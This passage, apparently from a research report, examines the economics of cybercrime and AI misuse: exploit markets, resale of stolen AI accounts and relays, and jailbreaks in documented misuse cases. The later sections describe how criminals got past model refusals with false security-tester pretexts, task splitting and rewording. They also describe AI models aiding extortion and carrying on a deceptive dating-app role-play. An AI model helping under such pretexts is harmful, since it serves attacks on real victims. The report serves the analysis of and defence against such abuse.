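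The fifth version of EPSS came out in June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports its accuracy as a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.025, because attackers exploit one flaw in 40. The new version scored 0.633 and the previous one 0.514 on the same data. A score of 0.633 does not mean that 63 percent of the forecasts were right. A team that patched every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more, instead of using EPSS, would have to patch over half of the catalogue, and most of that work would go on flaws that attackers never exploit.

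Empirical Security both builds the model and graded it, and other assessments are less favorable. Netzer (2026), in *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, examined 18 percent of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities over six months and found that the scores had not given early warning. NIST notes that EPSS "has known inaccurate values". A model that relies on signs of attackers' interest may raise its forecast only after attacks have begun. Its forecast is then close to assuming that attackers will keep doing what they are already doing, which is useful for deciding what to patch but is a weak test of economic theory.

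EPSS makes testable forecasts, since each one specifies a flaw, a period and a probability. This is possible because defenders share a numbered list of flaws and keep records of which ones attackers exploit. A similar forecast for AI safeguards would need a common list of jailbreaks and prompt injection methods, and a shared record of their use.

### Has AI made attackers less work-averse?

If AI makes exploits less work to develop, the work-averse model predicts shorter delays and attacks on a wider range of flaws. AI has helped people find more flaws. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37 percent. Microsoft's monthly release used to cover about 100 flaws, but the October 2026 release covered 1,415, of which attackers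 had exploited one.

The falling share of exploited flaws is weaker evidence of work aversion than it looks, because defenders found many of the new flaws by searching old code with AI and published them together with a fix. Attackers may never have wanted most of these flaws. The number of exploited flaws and the speed of exploitation are more informative. The security firm VulnCheck keeps its own, longer list of exploited flaws, and its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of its exploitation.

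| Time from publication to first known exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to a year | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year | 36% | 30% |

The median delay between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in 2026. The change was sharpest in the first full month after publication, when attackers began exploiting about seven flaws a month in 2025 and more than twelve a month in 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) describes the delays in 2025 as "highly consistent with 2024". Even so, three in ten newly exploited flaws in 2026 had been public for over a year.

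Google recorded a larger increase. Attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026, according to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). Zero-days accounted for eight a month in 2025 and 11 in 2026, so the number of exploited flaws that were already public rose from about 2.5 a month to seven. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to study patches and sample code, which would reduce the work of turning a published flaw into a working exploit. In one case, an AI system discovered a flaw in remote-access software, and six groups of attackers were exploiting it within about a week of its publication.

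Rapid7, another security firm, has published counts that support both views. Its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports that the number of severe new flaws that attackers exploited rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, however, newly exploited flaws held steady at about 40 while disclosures of severe flaws doubled to 8,539 (Rapid7, 2026).

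Attackers do not seem to favor flaws discovered with AI over other flaws. VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws discovered with AI and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Attackers also use AI to develop new exploits. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google caught an attacker who planned to make wide use of a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop.

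So far, AI seems to have sped up attackers more than it has widened the range of flaws they exploit. They already ignored most available flaws, and having more to choose from doesn't change that unless the new ones are more profitable. The same may be true of jailbreaks. Automated tools can find thousands of new ones, but a fraudster who already has one that works gains little from the rest.

### What exploits cost

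Records of attacks don't include the attackers' expenses, so researchers look at market prices. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) describes a Russian forum, which it calls RuMarket, where criminals traded well-known attack tools. Allodi first joined in 2011. After the Russian authorities arrested a prominent member in 2013, the forum expelled all inactive members, and Allodi needed more than six months of activity in related communities to get back in.

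Of the 38 packages on sale, the cheapest were exploit kits, which attack visitors to a web page with whichever exploit suits their software. Criminals paid a median of $400 to rent one for a typical three-week campaign. Exploits sold individually cost a median of $3,000 and as much as $8,000. Half of these reached the market within 75 days of the flaw's publication, compared with 294 days for exploits in kits. Nobody offered an exploit for a flaw that was still secret. Sellers typically replaced the exploits for a given maker's software after six months, and the slowest took about two years.

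Allodi then compared the market with Symantec's records of attacks. When the price of an exploit doubled, the odds that criminals used it on a mass scale halved. When the number of replies to the advertisement doubled, so did the odds. This is the most direct evidence that cost affects which attacks people make. The price may not be the whole cause, though, because new exploits are expensive and criminals have had less time to spread them.

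Many criminals can avoid exploits by buying access that someone else has already stolen. Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023), in *Malware Finances and Operations*, collected prices from two markets for such access. An infected computer, with its owner's saved passwords, had a median price of $5, and a single online account cost $7. A typical standalone exploit cost $3,000 on RuMarket, enough to buy access to 600 infected computers. These low prices support the prediction that resellers of AI access will rely on stolen accounts.

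Secret exploits are sold in a different market, where the final customers are mostly governments. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense publicly offered $5 million to $7 million for a set of exploits that could take over an iPhone. Its highest offer for a phone exploit in 2019 was $3 million. In August 2025 a new firm in the United Arab Emirates, Advanced Security Solutions, offered up to $20 million for a way to break into any smartphone with a text message.

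Buyers pay so much partly because exploits can stay secret for years. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied more than 200 exploits for the 2017 report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. The underlying flaws remained unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years after their discovery. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Once someone had found a flaw, writing a working exploit took a median of 22 days. The exploits all came from one source, so those from other sources may stay secret for longer or shorter periods.

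A $5 million exploit that lasts for the average lifetime costs its buyer about $725,000 a year. At the same yearly cost, an exploit that lasted six months would be worth about $360,000. A jailbreak that the provider will probably block within months should therefore sell for much less than a phone exploit, even if it took as much skill to find.

The price of a completed sale lies somewhere between the least the seller would accept and the most the exploit is worth to the buyer, but it doesn't show how close it is to either. The higher offers for iPhone exploits could mean that Apple has made its phones harder to attack, or that more governments want to attack them. An advertised offer is even less informative, because it doesn't show whether anyone accepted. A jailbreak might sell for $50 because it is easy to find, useless for making money or likely to stop working next week. The bounties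 that AI developers pay for jailbreaks are hard to interpret for similar reasons. A price is more useful to a forecaster alongside the number of sales and the time sellers spent on the work.

### Cheating in underground markets

A low price can also mean that the seller is lying. In the 2009 paper *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio studied chat channels where criminals advertised stolen card numbers and bank passwords for a tiny fraction of their face value. Earlier researchers had taken these advertisements as evidence of a rich and well-organised economy. Herley and Florêncio asked why a thief who could empty an account would sell the password for a few dollars.

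Part of their answer is the usual difficulty of turning stolen passwords and card numbers into cash, and the rest is cheating among the criminals. A buyer usually can't check stolen goods before paying, and can't go to the police if the goods are worthless. The channels were full of "rippers", who took the money and delivered nothing, or sold the same card number many times.

The economist George Akerlof described how dishonest sellers ruin a market, using the example of used cars. Suppose a working card number is worth $20 to a buyer, but four in five sellers are "rippers" who cheat their customers. A sensible buyer will pay no more than $4. A thief who could make $10 by using the card himself has no reason to sell it, so honest sellers leave, the share of rippers rises, and the price falls further.

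Herley and Florêncio describe the losses to rippers, who cheat other criminals, as a tax on every transaction. Criminals who work in gangs with people they trust avoid this tax, and they make most of the money. That leaves the open channels to newcomers, people without skills or connections, and the rippers who prey on them. Adding up the advertisements therefore gives an estimate of the underground economy that is much too high. Herley and Florêncio add that publishing such estimates attracts new criminals, who earn very little but still do a lot of damage.

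Allodi followed their reasoning in choosing to study RuMarket, whose administrators enforced the rules of trade. Every other market Allodi considered failed this or another credibility test. Advertisements for jailbroken models and cheap AI accounts need the same caution, because they show that somebody hopes to find a buyer, but the seller may have nothing that works.

### What spammers earn, and who handles their money

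Researchers have only occasionally been able to measure a criminal business from the inside. In 2008 Chris Kanich and colleagues did so for *Spamalytics* by taking over a small part of Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in advertisements for an online pharmacy to lead to a harmless copy of the shop, and counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

Over 26 days, the computers they controlled sent almost 350 million of these emails. Mail servers accepted about a quarter of them. Around 10,500 people visited the shop, and 28 tried to buy something, or about one for every 12 million emails sent. The purchases would have come to $2,731.88, or about $8 per million emails.

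Hiring someone to send spam cost just under $80 per million emails at the time, about ten times what the campaign earned per million. Kanich and colleagues suggest that Storm's owners were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves, since a network of hijacked computers costs its owners very little to use. The researchers estimated that the whole network could have earned about $3.5 million a year from pharmacy spam. The owners could therefore profit at a success rate that would have lost money for anyone paying the market price, but even a small charge per email would have wiped out their profit.

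Charging for each email was never practical, so Kirill Levchenko and colleagues looked for another way to raise spammers' costs. For *Click Trajectories*, published in 2011, they spent three months following the links in spam for drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They identified the companies that registered the domain names and hosted the sites, and bought goods to find out which banks processed the payments. Three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the goods advertised in the spam they studied. Spammers can replace a lost domain name within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank takes much longer, and few banks were willing to handle these payments.

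*Priceless*, a 2012 paper by Damon McCoy and colleagues, tracks what happened when brand owners tried to cut sellers off from their banks. The brand owners made test purchases, identified the bank behind each one and complained to the card networks, which could penalise the bank. Banks then closed the sellers' accounts. Several operations that sold pirated software shut down or dropped the brands that had complained. Pharmacies coped better because they found other banks, but they lost sales while they switched. Sellers also began screening customers to keep out test buyers.

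This is better evidence than a survey of prices, because researchers could watch how attackers responded when somebody raised their costs. The pressure worked best when the same brand owner kept it up and the sellers had few other banks to turn to. It did not require better spam filters or safer computers. Similarly, an AI provider that wants to discourage resellers might get more from targeting a service the resellers would struggle to replace, such as a payment processor, than from closing thousands of accounts that cost a few dollars each.

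### Attacks that the sensors miss

Most of this evidence comes from sensors that are good at detecting mass attacks. Symantec's data came largely from consumers' computers, which well-funded intruders rarely target, and Allodi says the results apply only to untargeted attacks. An intruder who uses a secret exploit once, against one company, adds one event to a record of 75.7 million if the sensors detect it. According to the RAND figures, the flaw behind that exploit could stay out of the public catalogue for years.

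Lists of exploited flaws also have gaps. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck watched attackers exploit 61 flaws on vulnerable decoy machines, and the US government's list included only 12 of them. Google Threat Intelligence Group cautions that its count of zero-days covers only the cases it tracked. Records also depend on where defenders look, so a rise in recorded exploitation can partly reflect better detection.

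The bias matters most for forecasts about states and rival developers. Criminals who attack millions of people leave enough evidence for researchers to compare their choices with their costs. Someone who wants one company's model weights may need to succeed only once, and has good reason to hide the theft.

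## Observed attacks: stolen accounts and resold access

Stolen AI accounts are sold in the same kinds of market as stolen bank passwords, so researchers can study the trade in the same way, by reading advertisements, buying samples and searching dumps of stolen data. Sellers usually offer ordinary use of a model at somebody else's expense. They rarely have to get past the model's refusals, because ordinary requests, such as help debugging a program, don't trigger them.

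Security firms call this kind of theft LLMjacking. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) dates the first reports to May 2024 and describes a commercial market by early 2026.

### Where the access comes from

When someone logs in to a website, their browser stores a session token, a string of characters that keeps them logged in. Programs that use an AI service identify themselves with an API key, which works like a password. Criminals steal both with infostealers, malicious programs that people install by accident, for example with a doctored copy of a game. Anyone with a valid session token is already logged in, so the account's password and second login step offer no protection.

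*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes data stolen from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and examined by threat researchers at Okta, a company that sells login software. Somebody had posted the data for free on the messaging service Telegram on August 2, 2026, as sellers often do to attract subscribers. Kirk reports thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies, but most were for Google and Microsoft, whose tokens also open email and much else. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* lists 561 tokens for Anthropic accounts, of which 164 had not expired, and only 24 working API keys for AI services. Even an unexpired token may fail if the provider has noticed the theft. But this was one free sample, and sellers presumably keep their best stock for paying customers.

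Resellers also exploit the free credit that AI companies and cloud providers give new customers to spend on models. Fraudsters open accounts in bulk to collect it. Kirk describes an AI video company that received over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses. Kirk dates this to a single month of 2026, whereas Okta's *Free tokens for sale* gives a period from June 2023 to July 2026. One of the two must be wrong. The shorter period would mean about 3,500 attempts a day, and the longer one fewer than 100.

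The payments company Stripe handles sign-ups for many AI firms. In May 2026 its chief executive said that one in six new customer sign-ups came from people stealing AI usage (Roberts, 2026, *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking…*). Tokens are the units of text by which AI firms bill. Another Stripe executive told Roberts that abuse of free trials had more than doubled in six months.

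The third source is servers that anyone on the internet can use without a password. Some run open-weight models, and others pass requests on to paid models at the owner's expense. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, set up decoy servers for the firm Pillar Security and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. They describe one party scanning the internet for open servers, a second testing them, usually two to eight hours later, and a marketplace selling the access. The marketplace offered models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 percent below the official price. By late January, though, 60 percent of the traffic to the decoys came from a separate campaign looking for ways into companies' internal systems, so the 35,000 sessions overstate the interest in resale.

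### Pooling the accounts

The free credit on a single account soon runs out, and providers close many stolen accounts, so resellers pool accounts behind a relay. A relay is a server that sends each customer's request through whichever account still works and returns the answer. Willison (2026), a software developer summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, notes that most relays run on legitimate open-source software for spreading requests across accounts.

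The largest market appears to be Chinese, and its customers call the relays "transfer stations." Qian found in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that hardly anyone runs the whole supply chain. Some merchants register accounts in bulk, others supply foreign phone numbers or payment cards, and the relay's operator buys from them. If a provider shuts down one operator, the suppliers and customers remain, so another operator can soon take over the business.

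In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a related practice, in which software takes free access meant for a company's website or app and makes it available to other programs. They found 513 such projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, drawing on 64 AI services. Most of this software imitates the messages sent by the company's own website or app. On 19 percent of the routes they traced, the software could choose among several accounts and so draw on several free allowances. Of the 62 services whose terms they could read, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved.

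Owners created 93 percent of the 513 repositories in 2026, and almost half between August and October. This probably reflects real growth, but a search in November 2026 would also miss older projects that their owners had since deleted. Many of the projects are probably individuals' attempts to avoid paying for a subscription, rather than businesses. The median project had one star (a GitHub bookmark), while the ten most popular had 89 percent of all stars. Hou and colleagues could follow 199 projects for three full months after the month of their creation, and 55 percent of those had no further work in that time.

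### What a reseller earns

One reseller, Poison Claude, has disclosed enough for a rough estimate of its margin. According to Okta, it sells access to Anthropic's models through accounts with $100 of free credit from Amazon's cloud service, and charges customers 5 to 15 percent of the official price. Its operators also accidentally exposed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active.

Each $100 credit therefore brings in $5 to $15. Okta does not report what Poison Claude pays for an account. If it pays $7, the median price Nurmi and colleagues found for a stolen online account, its profit on each account depends on the price it charges and how much of the credit it can use before the provider closes the account.

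| Price charged, as a share of the official price | Profit if the reseller uses all $100 | Profit if the provider closes the account at $50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$2.00 | −$4.50 |
| 10% | $3.00 | −$2.00 |
| 15% | $8.00 | $0.50 |

The estimate leaves out the cost of running the relay. It also leaves out another $100 of credit that Amazon offers customers who complete certain tasks, which would double the income. But the margin is clearly thin in dollars, despite the large discount. Adding a few dollars to the cost of each account, or closing accounts a little sooner, could turn a profit into a loss.

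Resellers have other ways to earn money. Qian reports that transfer stations usually charge one yuan, about 14 cents, for a dollar's worth of usage. Their operators keep costs down by collecting free credits, splitting a $200 monthly subscription among several customers and, in some cases, opening accounts with stolen cards. Some send requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. They can also keep a copy of every conversation and sell it as training data. Several Chinese developers have said that these records are the real source of profit and that cheap access is only a way to attract customers, but Qian could not establish how common this is. (Rival developers also use networks of relays for illicit distillation.)

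### Why people buy

Qian's list of buyers includes professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Okta found resold access at 70 to 90 percent below subscription prices, which is reason enough for many customers to buy it. Others have no legitimate way to get access. Anthropic does not sell to users in China, and *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, written by a Chinese author, calls the relays that resell access a "lifeline" to the leading models. A commenter replied that anyone who can easily buy access at a tenth of the price has little reason to pay in full, so some of these customers might stay with the relays even if the restrictions ended. A regional block may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it also gives resellers customers who cannot buy from the provider.

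Some customers want anonymity. Resellers take cryptocurrency and often don't ask for personal details, and the AI provider sees the relay's internet address instead of the customer's. This helps criminals, although the reseller can read everything they send.

Buying stolen access does not remove a model's refusals. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) rates five routes to a model from an attacker's point of view. It gives stolen API keys four out of five for the model's capability but only one out of five for its compliance with offensive requests. Buyers who want forbidden output therefore still need a jailbreak, as in Microsoft's case over stolen keys and forbidden images.

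### Do buyers get the model they paid for?

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They audited three of the resellers between September and December 2025, testing eight models from each. Their main test sends questions to the service and compares the answers with those of known models. The known model with the most similar answers is the most likely source.

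In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers appeared to come from a different model from the one advertised. In three more, they appeared to come from the right model but differed unusually widely from the official version's answers. Two resellers appeared to supply GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, as GPT-5, and one of them charged the full official GPT-5 price. The third reseller charged 9 percent more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini and appeared to supply Qwen2.5-7B, also a small open-weight model.

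To check the test, Zhang and colleagues built six services, three honest and three that secretly swapped models. The test was right 96 percent of the time and wrongly flagged honest services 3 percent of the time. At that rate, testing 24 honest services would produce about one false alarm. Real relays may also add hidden instructions or change a model's settings, which could cause more errors than in the trial.

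Four of the 11 mismatches don't look like attempts to cut costs, because the answers pointed to a newer or larger model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Careless routing or a test error seems more likely than deliberate fraud in those cases. A service can also pass the test and still perform poorly. All three resellers appeared to supply the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their versions answered only about 37 percent of the questions on a medical exam correctly, compared with 84 percent for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

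The rippers in Herley and Florêncio's chat channels usually delivered nothing of value, but an AI reseller with monthly customers can make more money by substituting a weaker model that is almost good enough. The swap is hard to notice in everyday use. Qwen2.5-7B scored 43 percent on difficult science questions, close to GPT-4o-mini's 45 percent, and fell clearly behind only on competition mathematics, where it scored 3 percent against 14 percent. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between a service's price and its loss of accuracy, though with only 24 cases they could have missed a modest one.

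Some sellers also cheat their buyers in cruder ways. Okta found one selling accounts at the AI video company for $40 each and falsely promising that they would become paid memberships when the free trial ended. A large criminal forum had already banned the seller for defrauding customers. Wixey's *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums* describes twenty fake marketplaces in an older part of the underground economy.

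Sellers try to reassure buyers with round-the-clock support and money-back guarantees, according to Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins*. Zhang and colleagues also saw services displaying verification badges for their models, but a dishonest reseller can display one too. Chinese directories rank the relays by price and service reliability, but a relay can do well on both while supplying the wrong model.

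### How far to trust the figures

Many of these numbers come from companies that sell defences against these attacks. Okta sells protection against fake sign-ups and stolen sessions, Stripe sells a fraud detector, and Pillar Security sells protection for AI systems. This affects which cases they publicise, though it does not make their counts wrong. Hou and colleagues cite a Stripe analysis that found suspected abuse of multiple accounts in 7.4 percent of sign-ups at AI companies, less than half of the one in six that Stripe's chief executive mentioned. The two figures may cover different periods or kinds of fraud.

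Reported losses are even less representative. Okta cites a stolen key that cost one organisation $600,000 in credits, a bill of nearly $1 million at another and a $25,000 bill for a software architect. Victims notice and report bills this large, but they may not notice a thief who spends $30. Some estimates assume that a thief uses a stolen account at its maximum rate all day, so they give an upper limit rather than a typical loss. Thieves also earn much less than victims lose. A thief who resells $1 million of stolen usage at a tenth of the official price takes in $100,000.

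The evidence fits the prediction that people who profit from access will mostly steal, fake or share accounts. Resellers advertise free credits and stolen logins, and Hou and colleagues found that published code also relies on accounts and allowances. The closest example to an attack on a model was a project that used the customer-service chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle to write code. However, a company that monitors logins will find stolen logins whether or not jailbreaks are common. Nobody has counted stolen logins and jailbreaks across the same set of crimes, so the share of AI crime that relies on stolen, fake or shared accounts is unknown.

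### Which defences changed what sellers do

Suppliers' clearest response was to identity checks, which Anthropic began requiring for some users in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, these users must show a physical government ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Qian reports that suppliers can get around such checks with AI-generated documents and faces, or through agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass the check in person. Qian relies partly on informal conversations and does not say how many accounts suppliers obtain this way.

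Identity checks may still deter the cheapest kind of resale, that of free credits. In an earlier black market for identities verified by iris scan, sellers charged just under $30 each, more than the $5 to $15 a reseller earns from a free credit. A reseller might be able to afford that price for a $200 subscription that many customers share, provided the account survives for a few months. Identity checks should therefore push resellers away from free credits and towards shared or stolen accounts. Providers could confirm this shift from the accounts they close.

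Okta recommends that services require a passkey, a login credential tied to the user's device, at sign-up. It has not seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks, and argues that requiring them would make bulk registration unprofitable. That may be right, but the absence of passkeys from past fraud doesn't show that fraudsters would give up if every service required them. Fraudsters have little reason to use passkeys while so many services accept a disposable email address.

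Passkeys also don't protect against stolen session tokens, which let a thief skip the login. Google began encrypting sensitive data in Chrome in 2024, but infostealer makers quickly found ways around it. A newer method ties each session to the device where it began. Some browsers now support this, including Chrome for Windows since March 2026, but each website has to adopt it too.

Cancelling leaked API keys seems to have made searching uploaded files for them unattractive to attackers. Fishbein collected 647 keys from files that people had uploaded to a malware-scanning service, and about 99.5 percent no longer worked. Fishbein infers that AI providers search the same files and cancel any keys they find, although many of the files were old and some keys would have expired anyway. Fishbein concludes that an attacker would do better to look for unprotected servers.

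Blocking fake sign-ups can remove a lot of abuse from one company. Roberts reports that after one of Stripe's clients did so, the proportion of sign-ups that became paying customers rose from one in 25 to one in three. If the client turned away no genuine customers, about 22 of every 25 earlier sign-ups were fake. Nobody reported where the fraudsters went. In a related fraud, criminals make sign-up pages send expensive text messages. Okta's *Wide-scale, opportunistic SMS pumping attacks target customer sign-up pages* says these attackers abandoned targets that introduced new controls, but they may have moved on to other companies. Some startups have ended free trials altogether, which removes what the fraudsters were after but also makes it harder to win honest customers.

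Willison wants providers to let customers set a strict spending limit on each API key. If a stolen key stopped working after $50 of use, a reseller charging a tenth of the official price would earn only $5 from it, though the key would be no harder to steal.

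## Observed attacks: jailbreaks in documented misuse

Refusals hinder some crimes much more than others. A fraudster can get a love letter translated just by asking, but someone who asks for ransomware will usually get a refusal. AI companies' reports on the misuse they catch describe what criminals do after a refusal, and few of the methods take much skill.

### Excuses, fragments and second attempts

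Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped steal passwords and files, and studied the victims' finances to work out how much each could pay. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data unless the victims paid, usually demanding between $75,000 and $500,000.

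To get this help, the criminal claimed to be a security tester working under contract and put the claim in a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. Real testers break into their clients' networks, and the model could not check whether a contract existed.

The false pretext probably took a few minutes to write, and the criminal used the same one for every victim. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid, but the lowest demand was $75,000. Someone expecting that much could have afforded a far more expensive jailbreak. The crude method therefore shows how little effort the criminal needed to get past the safeguard, but it is weak evidence of how much the access was worth.

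Other users break a forbidden task into pieces. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests ChatGPT refused. The developer then asked for components that also have legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. According to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT*, the people behind ScopeCreep, another piece of malware, opened ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses and used each for one session to make one small improvement. Each account would have contained only a fragment of the project.

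Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a rare refusal rate from a documented case. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance malware, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the developer spread the work over smaller sessions. Even a 90 percent refusal rate is a modest obstacle to someone with free accounts and time to spare. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is 65 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated refusals may alert the provider, so the true chance could be much lower.

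Some users respond to a refusal by asking again in milder terms. An Istanbul company used Claude to build a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, which it sold as a service. When Claude objected to a document as political defamation, the company toned down the wording and continued. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported similar behaviour among users of Gemini, Google's model. In January 2025 it wrote that attackers had tried basic rewording and publicly available jailbreaks, without success. That November it described a user who was refused, claimed to be taking part in a security competition, and then got help.

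The table sorts eleven of the better-documented cases from Anthropic and OpenAI in which the users wanted money. The sorting is rough because the companies don't use these categories and some users combined methods.

| How the users got help | Cases | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| A false pretext | 1 | The 2025 extortion campaign |
| Splitting the task into harmless-looking requests | 1 | The Russian-speaking malware developer |
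| Rewording refused requests | 1 | The Malaysian election platform |
| Ordinary-looking requests, with no refusal reported | 5 | North Korean remote workers, a group of investment scams, a romance scam, a fake legal service, a network of dating apps |
| The provider does not explain | 3 | A ransomware seller, data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters group, a group that attacked AI companies |
| A universal jailbreak | 0 | |

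The three unexplained cases matter because all of them involved work that a model should often refuse. The ransomware seller charged $400 to $1,200 and apparently couldn't write the encryption without Claude. Anthropic describes the product in detail but not how the seller got the model to help. The seller may have used a universal jailbreak, but the other cases give no reason to think one was necessary.

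This fits the prediction that criminals will rely on public tricks and simple pretexts. Anthropic's 2026 report describes only one systematic search for a bypass, in which a rival AI developer tested more than twelve thousand requests to find ways to extract Claude's reasoning. A company that wants to collect millions of answers can spread the cost of such a search over far more uses than an ordinary fraudster can.

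### Fraud rarely needs a jailbreak

The five cases without a reported refusal are all forms of deception that take place outside the conversation with the model. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false identities. About 80 percent of their use was consistent with doing the jobs, such as writing code for websites, and an honest employee might have sent the same requests.

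Scammers mostly want translation and writing from AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian operation that posed as law firms and offered to recover money for fraud victims. Its staff most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from the victims. Workers in a separate romance scam were so unconcerned about detection that some gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

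A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of over 20 dating apps that promised human matches. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep chatting. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and nothing in a single conversation revealed how the studio made its money. In a few conversations, such as when a user mentioned a serious illness, the harm came up in Claude's reasoning, but its replies stayed in character.

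Better refusal training would have done little to stop most of this misuse, because the model would also have had to refuse honest customers who asked for translation or role-play. Account checks are more promising, because most of the dating studio's accounts belonged to known reseller networks, and Anthropic notes that its general measures against account abuse often catch such accounts.

People who want help with hacking are more likely to be refused. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds (560) had sought help developing malware, and almost as many wanted to disguise malicious code. Only 54 used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The paper does not report how many of the 832 were refused or how they responded,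 but this group has a much stronger reason than the scammers to look for a jailbreak.

For its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks some of these requests outright and sends riskier work with legitimate uses through a programme for verified security professionals. If the verification works, an attacker posing as a tester will need a convincing professional identity as well as a cover story. This would make the method used in the extortion campaign harder to use without cutting off real testers.

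### Criminal chatbots, then and now

Criminals can subscribe to services that claim to have found a jailbreak, instead of finding one themselves. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied the first wave of these services. They searched nine underground markets and forums for terms related to language models, covering November 2022 to October 2023. Of the 13,353 listings they collected, only 25 advertised malicious AI services, and these were for 14 different products. Adding projects that people had published openly elsewhere brought the sample to 212.

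Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 products and tried to identify the model behind each one. Several sent their customers' requests to OpenAI's models. FreedomGPT used a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 that didn't refuse anything. Across the whole sample, the researchers recovered 182 jailbreak prompts for models from several providers.

A seller can spread the fixed cost of a jailbreak over many subscribers, so sellers should be more willing than individual criminals to pay for a good one. In 2023 they had little need to, because short written prompts could jailbreak the models of the time. Most subscriptions cost between $65 and $199 a month, less than the $399 that Lin and colleagues give as the price of conventional malware.

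The best-known service, WormGPT, took in more than $28,000 in two months. At its listed price of about €109 a month, that is roughly 240 monthly payments worldwide. Some of these customers may never have received a chatbot. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT and two other services but never received access, and people on underground forums complained of the same problem. Forum users also accused the sellers of FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD of running scams. WormGPT's revenue shows that some people would pay for a criminal chatbot, but part of it may have gone to scammers who provided nothing in return.

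The name WormGPT was still in use in 2026, alongside newer services such as GhostGPT, KawaiiGPT and Xanthorox. Fishbein describes these as either modified open-weight models or jailbroken connections to commercial ones, sold by subscription and advertised as having no content filter. They can write phishing messages and simple malware but fall well short of the leading models on long, complicated attacks.

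In Fishbein's ratings, a buyer has to trade off willingness to help with attacks against capability. Criminal chatbots score five out of five for willingness and three for capability, while an ordinary account with a leading model, paid for anonymously through a middleman, scores two and five. These ratings are one researcher's judgements rather than test results, but they suggest why a capable criminal might put up with refusals, given how easily the extortionist dealt with them.

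### Customers who want the forbidden output itself

For most fraudsters a model's output is a means to something else, so a slightly different output will do. Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 involved buyers who wanted the output itself. The company filed the case in a Virginia court in December 2024, alleging that the group had collected Microsoft customers' exposed login credentials and used them to reach AI services. The group allegedly sold this access with instructions for producing forbidden material, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

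Content filters still apply when access is stolen, so the group also supplied software designed to help customers bypass them. The provider billed the owners of the stolen credentials and suspected them of the misuse.

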